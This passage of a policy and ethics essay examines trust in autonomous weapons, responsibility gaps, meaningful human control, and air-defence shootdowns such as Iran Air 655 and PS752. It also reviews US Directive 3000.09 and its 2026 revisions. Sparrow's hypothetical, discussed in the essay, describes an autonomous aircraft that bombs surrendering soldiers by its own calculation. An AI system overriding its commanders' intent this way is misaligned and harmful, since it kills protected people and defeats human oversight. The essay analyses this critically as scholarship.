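On this account, a weapon can disappoint people but cannot betray them. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about robots, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes that some philosophers consider trust in artefacts a category mistake. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) is less strict and allows for AI systems that people treat as appropriate targets of trust. But a gun does not understand a white flag. If it holds fire, its makers or operators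 arranged for that, so a soldier who surrenders to it is really trusting them.

### Roff and Danks's argument

Heather Roff and David Danks (2018), in *"Trust but Verify"*, argue that soldiers at present have no way to develop the trust that autonomous weapons require. The argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers need only "thin" trust in equipment. It is enough to know what a rifle or a truck will do in familiar conditions.
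2. Soldiers need "thick" trust in one another, because battle produces situations that training did not cover. They then have to know why a comrade acts, which means knowing that person's values, beliefs and dispositions.
3. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to new situations, and may do new things even in familiar ones, so soldiers cannot predict it well enough for thin trust.
4. Soldiers can't easily learn the weapon's reasons either. It has no human beliefs or desires, and the way armies buy weapons and train units gives soldiers little chance to understand what it has instead.

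In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call it a paradox that more autonomy leads to less trust. They suggest three remedies and think armies may need all of them. A specialist could handle the weapon, the whole unit could train with it on low-stakes missions, and a new development and buying process could ensure that everyone understands it.

The slides define these weapons more narrowly than Directive 3000.09 does. The weapon must not only select and engage targets but also respond to changes of context and plan beyond its immediate goal. Roff and Danks thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future, so the argument does not cover most automated weapons now in service.

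Thick trust also differs from trust in Baier's sense. A soldier might understand a weapon's priorities well enough to predict what it would do on an unfamiliar street without thinking it cared about anyone. Officers try to understand enemy commanders in the same way. A weapon could therefore one day meet Roff and Danks's standard and still be something people only rely on.

The third premise is the most doubtful, as one of Danks's own examples shows. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to "clear this room of hostile forces". The person who gives the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. The first uncertainty may be harmless, just as we can rely on a strong chess program to make legal moves without knowing which move it will make next. A weapon that chose its own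 route but never fired at an unarmed person would be predictable in the way that matters most. However, nobody has fully specified what counts as "hostile", as programmers can with the rules of chess.

### A mine, a ship's gun and a search drone

Thin trust concerns whether a weapon will do what its users expect, not whether they should use it. A mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, so the soldiers who lay it can have all the thin trust they need. Villagers can predict what it will do too, but it will still kill them if they step on it.

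A ship's gun in automatic mode also seems to need only thin trust, because people wrote its criteria. But thin trust can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when a machine follows fixed rules, as it did when the USS Jarrett's gun, which had not learned or adapted, locked onto chaff and hit a friendly battleship. The crew needed to notice that conditions had changed and take the gun out of automatic mode. To do that, they had to know the gun's rules, but not any values.

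The argument is strongest for a drone that an army sends to search a town for enemy fighters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) considers a recognition program whose workings nobody can follow, and which wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator who has to decide whether to fire can check the video, see that there is no weapon and hold fire. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can stop the attack. Users also cannot easily set limits to prevent the mistake, because they may not know what would cause it.

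This problem would arise even if the drone made no plans and its program never changed in flight, so Roff and Danks's worry also applies to simpler weapons than the ones they defined. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes trust in these weapons as a binary choice between treating them as tools, which need only be predictable, and treating them as moral agents. The search drone fits neither description, because its users cannot predict what it will attack and it is not a moral agent.

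### Soldiers as handlers

Nathan Gabriel Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, replies that trust does not require knowing what another mind is thinking. People trust each other without knowing this, and armies work with dogs that sometimes disobey. A dog's handler may not be able to explain its behaviour but has a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that soldiers learn to handle opaque weapons in the same way, and so gain through familiarity the trust that Roff and Danks thought required understanding the weapon's reasons.

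Wood wants handlers present long before combat, while developers train the system, so that the handlers can see the data it learns from and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it themselves. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to let the weapon operate, and would refuse if the risk to civilians was too high. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. They would also be responsible for what the weapon did, as a dog's handler is if the dog bites someone.

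Practice with a system's failures is a sensible part of this plan, and in at least one small experiment it made people check an automatic adviser more carefully. The rest of the plan is largely untested. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. If weapon handlers are similar, familiarity could make them overconfident.

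Wood also sets out several ways in which the comparison with dogs fails:

- *Copies.* One dog's mistake affects the people near it, but a network can spread an error in one AI system to many weapons.
- *Causes of error.* Dogs err through fear or frenzy. AI systems err because of programming faults, bad training data or enemy interference, so a handler would have to learn quite different warning signs.
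- *Sincerity.* A dog can show genuine feeling toward its handler, and it is unclear how a machine could.
- *Attachment.* Armies want machines that they can afford to lose, but soldiers grow fond of them. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot.

For the last problem, Wood suggests pairing the handler with a program that can move from one machine to another, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a drone is lost. A more serious problem is that dogs and programs make mistakes for different reasons. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, whereas a recognition program can report high confidence when it is wrong. A handler also needs time to get to know a program, and an update can change its behaviour overnight. If a drone has no radio link, the handler can't control it after launch, so the handler's feel for it is useful only before then.

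The result would probably not be trust in the strict sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether someone who monitors another person beyond a certain point still trusts them. A good handler watches constantly, which seems more like careful reliance, and that may be the better attitude toward a weapon.

Wood and Rebera are more cautious. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system if a more predictable one or a person can do the job. The main exception is when a commander would otherwise become unable to make sound judgements, for example because an enemy has opened a second front. This exception is reasonable, but it means using the least understood systems when people have little attention to spare for them.

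### Who answers for the deaths?

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raises a different objection, which concerns blame. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because an army that does without this treats its enemies like vermin. There are three candidates, and Sparrow rejects them all:

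- *The programmers* may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they no longer control what it does, just as parents do not control their grown-up children.
- *The commander* answers for a stray artillery shell, having accepted that risk. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to punish an officer for a choice that the officer did not control.
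- *The machine* cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer in the way punishment requires, it would count as a moral person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare nobody.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame. His objection applies mainly to future machines. He accepts that the autonomous weapons in use in 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. However, he thinks antipersonnel mines already fail the test because nobody decides whom they kill.

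Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a weapon to an agent not competent to use it is negligent and responsible for the result. This argument convincingly shows that a commander can be at fault for releasing a machine even without controlling its later choices, but it does not cover a commander who had good reason to think the machine competent.

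Simpson and Müller assign responsibility in that case as engineers do for a bridge. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge fails because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame. With weapons, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their duty, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would then be to blame.

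Sharing responsibility in this way seems fairer than Wood's proposal, which places much of the responsibility on a handler who may have had little say over the training data or the mission. But Simpson and Müller's scheme depends on a regulator that sets a demanding standard and can check that it is met.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in war. They propose instead that a person of high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer, and a general whose career was at stake would probably ask harder questions before deployment. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and the families of the dead might feel that the real culprit had not been held responsible.

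Criminal law can hold commanders liable for crimes they should have known about, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. A commander could then be morally responsible and still escape conviction. The paper cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make the state liable for the harm instead of an individual.

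### Do fewer deaths matter more?

Some writers think the number of deaths matters more than who takes the blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, argues that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also do wrong. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller holds that a gap in accountability is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps probably cannot be compared cleanly.

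A lower death toll is not always enough, however. Simpson and Müller use invented policies for a population of 20 million to show why:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk for most, raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
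| Cut everyone's risk, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the second, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of others. Autonomous weapons would resemble this policy if they protected an army's own soldiers by endangering the enemy's civilians. They would resemble the fourth policy if they removed the risk to those soldiers and also made the civilians safer. Simpson and Müller permit the weapons only if they resemble the fourth policy and the risk to civilians is as low as technology allows.

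This is a better test than the total number of deaths, and an army that can meet it answers much of Sparrow's objection. But to apply it, an army must know how often its weapons and its soldiers wrongly kill civilians, and the evidence on both is poor.

### If the weapon never made a mistake

Suppose a weapon attacked only lawful targets that its commander meant to attack. No test could prove a weapon this reliable, but imagining one helps separate the objections to automated weapons. Soldiers could rely on it completely, so they would not need to know why it attacked a particular target. It would never bomb surrendering soldiers, as the weapon in Sparrow's example does. The commander would have intended the deaths that did occur and could answer for them.

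Some lawful attacks would still trouble people. Wood and Rebera mention "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has a clear shot at an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The enemy is generally a lawful target, but some soldiers in this position have not fired. A weapon that hit every lawful target would kill the enemy every time. Its makers could add exceptions, but Wood and Rebera doubt that anyone could list everything that might make a person hesitate.

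Others object to a machine taking part in killing, whatever the result. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard, 2017) rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a related objection, that these weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. The reply has some merit, since an artillery shell shows its victims no more respect than a drone does. Anyone who makes the objection has to explain why the gunner's intention counts and the drone commander's does not.

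The political objections depend least on the machine's characteristics. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) argues that talk of trustworthy systems distracts from the question of whom armies use them against, and for what purpose. NDU Press (2020), which belongs to the US National Defense University, published a warning that autonomous weapons might make wars easier to start and desensitise soldiers to violence. Perfectly reliable weapons could make wars even easier to start, because a government that expected no casualties of its own and no embarrassing mistakes would have less reason to hesitate before attacking.

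## When is human control over a weapon real?

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) reports that states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN broadly agree that people should keep some control over them. They disagree about what counts as control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has approved the shot, but may have no idea whether it was right.

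### Two definitions of meaningful control

Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to answer for each use of force. The phrase comes from a British campaign group, Article 36, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence paper of 2011 held that an aircraft could lawfully fire on the strength of its own sensors if its software properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 replied that the promise was too vague, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It proposed three requirements:

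- *Information.* The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason for choosing a particular object, and the likely effects of the attack.
- *Action.* A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

Article 36 applied these requirements to individual attacks. One attack may include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought. Others soon dropped the limit to individual attacks. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that "meaningful human control" could then refer to control over a whole weapon, over certain functions or over each attack. For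 a ship's gun in automatic mode, the sailor who switched it on took the positive step if a whole raid counts as one attack, but nobody took it if each burst is a separate attack.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more philosophical definition with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children are at the target, the system must detect them and change its behaviour as its commander's reasons require. It must also do so dependably. The paper describes an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

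The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This condition can fail even when nobody is careless, if no single person understands both. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

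On this definition, a person's approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss in 2003 is right, the Patriot did not meet the tracking condition, because an officer wanted to prepare the launchers but the system fired a missile. An autonomous weapon could meet both conditions if its users understood it well and used it only for suitable missions. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, because a commander can be in control of an indiscriminate weapon and be guilty of deliberately using it for an unlawful attack.

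The definition is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it is harder to use as a legal test because it leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them.

### The American alternative

The US Defense Department avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09 instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations. A person may exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling it afterwards.

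A commander who sends a munition to hunt for radars in a defined area may therefore have exercised enough judgement before launch. Article 36 would also ask whether anyone knew enough about the particular radar the munition attacked.

The American phrase is easier to apply to defences that must react within seconds. But it sets no minimum, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail it. Article 36's standard has a clear minimum, but a strict reading would rule out the automatic mode on guns that have defended warships for decades.

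### How much time is left for a person?

Suppose a missile flies toward a ship at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first sees it 14 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in:

14,000 ÷ 700 = 20 seconds

Suppose also that the crew wants to destroy it at least 2.8 kilometres away, to keep the wreckage off the ship, and that the interceptor also averages 700 metres a second. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the time goes:

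| What takes the time | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar confirms that it has detected a real object | 3 | 17 |
| The computer classifies the object and sends an identification query | 3 | 14 |
| The interceptor leaves its launcher after the order | 1 | 13 |
| The interceptor flies 2.8 kilometres | 4 | 9 |
| Safety margin: the missile's last 2.8 kilometres | 4 | 5 |

A person has five seconds to notice the alert, read the screen, decide and press a button. There is no time to see whether the first interceptor misses before launching another, because the first would have to be in the air when the missile appeared.

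The person's share of the time depends heavily on how early the radar detects the missile. Detection at 28 kilometres would double the total time to 40 seconds but raise the person's share from five seconds to 25, because the other steps would take no longer. A slower missile also leaves the person more time. One flying at 280 metres a second and detected at 14 kilometres would leave 29 seconds.

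Some real systems are about as fast as this example. Bode and Watts cite a report that the Russian-made Tor-M1 can launch a missile as little as eight seconds after identifying a target. They argue that at such speeds, a rule requiring a person to approve the shot may in practice give that person only a brief chance to veto the machine's choice.

### A formal role without the means to judge

In their study of air defences, Bode and Watts argue that human control can become "meaningless" even where an operator formally makes the final decision. The operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know what else is happening in the area, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. Time pressure, complex software and automation bias make this harder.

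A formal requirement may achieve little by itself. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley, quoted by Bode and Watts, thinks "a warm body" at the control station can be enough to satisfy it.

Two of their main examples are airliners. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. International investigators concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement. A Buk battery normally includes a vehicle with a large search radar and another for command, but this launcher seems to have operated without either. Its crew probably had no link to civilian air traffic control, so they could see that something was flying at 33,000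 feet but couldn't tell what it was. In the previous four weeks, ground fire and other attacks had brought down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the region, so the crew may well have expected another.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to an Iranian commander, the crew could not get through to ask for permission to fire and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's aviation authority later said that the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees.

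Both cases show that someone can decide to fire without being able to judge the target. They are weaker evidence that automation was to blame. The Buk crew apparently lacked equipment that would have given it more information, and nobody has established how much of the engagement was automatic. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner's flight would not have matched the computer's criteria for a cruise missile. If they are right, the system might not have fired on the airliner in automatic mode.

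Bode and Watts also chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so their study cannot show how often operators with the same limited role have prevented a bad shot. Some of the most effective controls lay outside the launchers. Ukraine and Iran had both left their airspace open, and closing it would have protected the airline passengers even if the missile crews understood little.

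### The climbing airliner and the USS Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had more time. On 3 July 1988, the ship's Aegis radar detected Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes.

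The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and climbed steadily along its assigned route to Dubai. Early in the flight, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, a sailor picked up an identification signal that matched an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away from the airport. The signal never came back, but the air defence team kept treating the airliner as an F-14. The pilot did not answer the ship's warnings.

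When the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending. The sailor's own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console but passed on the report without checking it. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

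The false report also reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Investigators could not fully explain the mistake. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, the sailor had seen what he expected of an attacking fighter. Bode and Watts point instead to how the system displayed information. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number might have found an aircraft that really was descending, in which case the system's design helped cause the crew's error.

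Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the crew and not Aegis, but this does not mean that Aegis should have made the decision. The system recorded the airliner's height correctly, but Crowe noted that it could not identify the type of aircraft. He also thought that an unidentified aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. An automatic rule based on the aircraft's course, distance and silence might therefore also have caused Aegis to fire at the climbing airliner.

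According to Bode and Watts, a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had no Aegis system of its own but shared the Vincennes's data. Its captain decided not to fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This suggests that a person could reach the right judgement from the same information, though the Sides was about 18 miles away and was not in the gunfight.

The case for better interfaces is stronger. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he had to rely on what people told him. Crowe recommended looking for a way for the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

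It is uncertain whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the report of a descent was decisive, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been "pivotal". Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and might have missed the correct altitude even on a better display.

Puscas argues that an interface provides effective control only if it is easy to use and its operators are properly trained. She warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning can complicate the operator's job and so weaken control.

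### Fast approval of suggested targets in Gaza

The time to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile is fixed, but for most targets on the ground people can take longer. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers that a program called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said they mainly checked that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

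The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. The records that could settle the dispute are not public.

If the officers' account is right, the checks could have caught few mistakes. About 100 of every 1,000 suggestions would be wrong, and confirming that the target was male would catch only the errors in which the target was a woman or girl. Checking 1,000 suggestions takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, or 500 hours at half an hour each. The army could have made time for longer checks by assigning more analysts or attacking fewer people, but a ship's crew can't use either method to get more time to stop a missile.

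*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that including a person in a system does not guarantee effective control, especially when the system works far faster and on a far larger scale than people can.

### Should another standard replace meaningful control?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, considers "meaningful" too vague and too passive a term for human control, since an operator can have a kill switch and never think about using it. He proposes "mindful human control", which would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. For example, he suggests that a weapon's interface could make users check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute makes a similar proposal, which he calls "meaningful human deliberation".

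That would be a sensible safeguard against hurried approval of the kind alleged in Gaza. It suits missile defence poorly, because a crew with five seconds to decide has to rush, and Holland Michel writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". Attentive people can also misjudge. The sailor on the Vincennes who wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending repeated his warning at every opportunity, because he feared that others would forget the aircraft.

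An inquiry focused mainly on an operator's state of mind might also overlook a broken radio link or a poor display. Bode and Watts object that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for faults in how armed forces design and run these systems.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose moving the human role further from the decision to fire. They think "control" implies supervising a machine too closely, and that requiring it limits the machine's military advantages. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to act. They note that the UN's expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

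One advantage of their proposal is that people make decisions when they have time to do so. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and can adapt when the plan no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A drone can stay within a boundary or a time limit, but it may not detect that the enemy has surrendered and its mission no longer has a purpose. Without firm limits and a way to recall the weapon, "command" could amount to leaving it unsupervised.

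### When a slow human makes defence worse

Requiring human approval can also lead to deaths. Hawley wrote that the Air Force's 2003 permission rule "took Patriot out of the fight". In the invented example above, if a person took ten seconds instead of five, the interceptor would not launch until the missile was 2.1 kilometres away, and would meet it only about one kilometre from the ship.

But more time does not always lead to a better decision. In May 1987, according to Bode and Watts, the crew of the USS Stark watched an Iraqi aircraft for an hour, and the ship's captain decided not to engage it. The aircraft then hit the Stark with missiles. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to fire first, and less than 14 months after the attack, the Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

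The objection is convincing when fast weapons are heading for a ship or base and few other aircraft are nearby. It is much weaker for attacks on a building, a parked vehicle or a suspect at home, where waiting another half hour seldom puts the attacker in danger. In those cases an army has little excuse for approving targets faster than people can assess them.

With the fastest defences, people must exercise most of their control before the alarm. They can limit where, when and at what kinds of object the weapon may fire, and keep civilian aircraft away. Bode and Watts warn that these limits can fail, so someone must also notice when conditions change and switch the weapon out of automatic mode, as the crew of the USS Jarrett failed to do.

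## Who decides whether an automated weapon may be used?

When a weapon's crew has only seconds to judge a target, the officials who approved the weapon have already made many of the important choices. Those officials normally work for the government that wants the weapon, because no international body licenses weapons. In the United States, Congress and the courts have also become involved, and in 2026 an AI company fought the Pentagon over whether a supplier may set its own limits.

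### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target.

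The last of these is fairly easy to answer for a rifle. For a drone that recognises vehicles by itself, the answer depends on how often the software is wrong and how many civilians drive through the area. Lawyers therefore need test results from places like those where commanders will use the drone, and they might reasonably approve it for the open sea but not for a town. Governments seldom publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them, so the public learns little about a weapon's error rate from hearing that it has passed one.

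Directive 3000.09 requires two legal reviews of any autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before the weapon enters operational use. The Department of Defense also requires a legal review when a service modifies an existing autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### Tests and senior approval in the United States

The directive calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods to exploit a weapon's weaknesses. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. After the first operational tests, the armed services must keep collecting data and check after each software change that critical safety features still work. This is less strict than restarting the count of failure-free hours after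 every update, but it prevents a service from treating the new version as already tested.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two reviewers could therefore look at the same 300 error-free trials, which put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%, and disagree about whether to approve the weapon.

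Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further instructions. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

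Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The directive's wording would apply to new weapons roughly as follows:

| New weapon | Senior approval needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target an operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship against missiles, with an operator supervising | No | It defends people against urgent attacks and fires at objects |
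| Automatic gun defending an uncrewed boat against drones, with an operator supervising | No | A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Jammer that selects enemy drones by itself | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects |
| Munition that searches an area for radars by itself | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment |

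The exemption for defensive weapons is practical, since they have long been in service and usually fire at targets that are hard to mistake for civilians. But it covers the type of weapon behind some of the best-documented accidents. A new gun like the one on the USS Jarrett would be exempt, and a new missile battery like the Patriot probably would be too. The word "materiel" offers less protection than it may seem to, because a fighter jet is materiel even with a pilot aboard. The exemption removes only the extra scrutiny by senior officials, and exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews.

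The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior approval, and the checks that go with it, when there is an urgent military need. The separate sections on testing and legal review contain no such waiver, so on a plain reading a weapon needed urgently must still go through both. An army at war would probably have less time to do them well.

All of this is department policy, which a later secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

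### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to review the directive every year. The rewrite was due within 90 days, by 3 September, but the department appears to have published no revised text by early December. It may have missed the deadline or kept a new version to itself, so it is unclear what has changed, if anything.

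The memorandum gives only general hints of what the president wanted. It calls for the armed forces to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly, but also for "rigorous" testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention the senior approvals or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum's wording would allow either that or minor edits.

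NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Gallego worried that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less concerned and trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but this gives civilians less protection. The Patriot's history also shows that an army can want a reliable weapon and still trust it too much.

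A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and senior officials who believe it does may not notice if a revision fails to add that requirement.

Other changes in 2026 were meant to get weapons into service sooner. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for weapons that can stop drones. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. The command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Neither step abolishes a test, but people who must meet a deadline have less reason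 to wait for many more trials.

### Congress and the testing office

Congress could put the rules into law, which would make them harder for a secretary to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would begin to do this. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and require that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, end an attack and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

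The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill is not an attempt to stop them.

A requirement for manual control would be hard to apply to munitions that fly beyond radio range, where armies most want them to find their own targets. Whether these munitions could comply would depend largely on whether a preset time limit or boundary counted as a way to intervene. The bill also does not precisely define "appropriate levels of human judgment", though its list of features goes further than the directive does.

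The committee's most useful provision may be the one that would have the Pentagon keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could include the bad recommendations that operators reject, which now seldom become public. It would help outsiders only if Congress received enough detail and published some of it.

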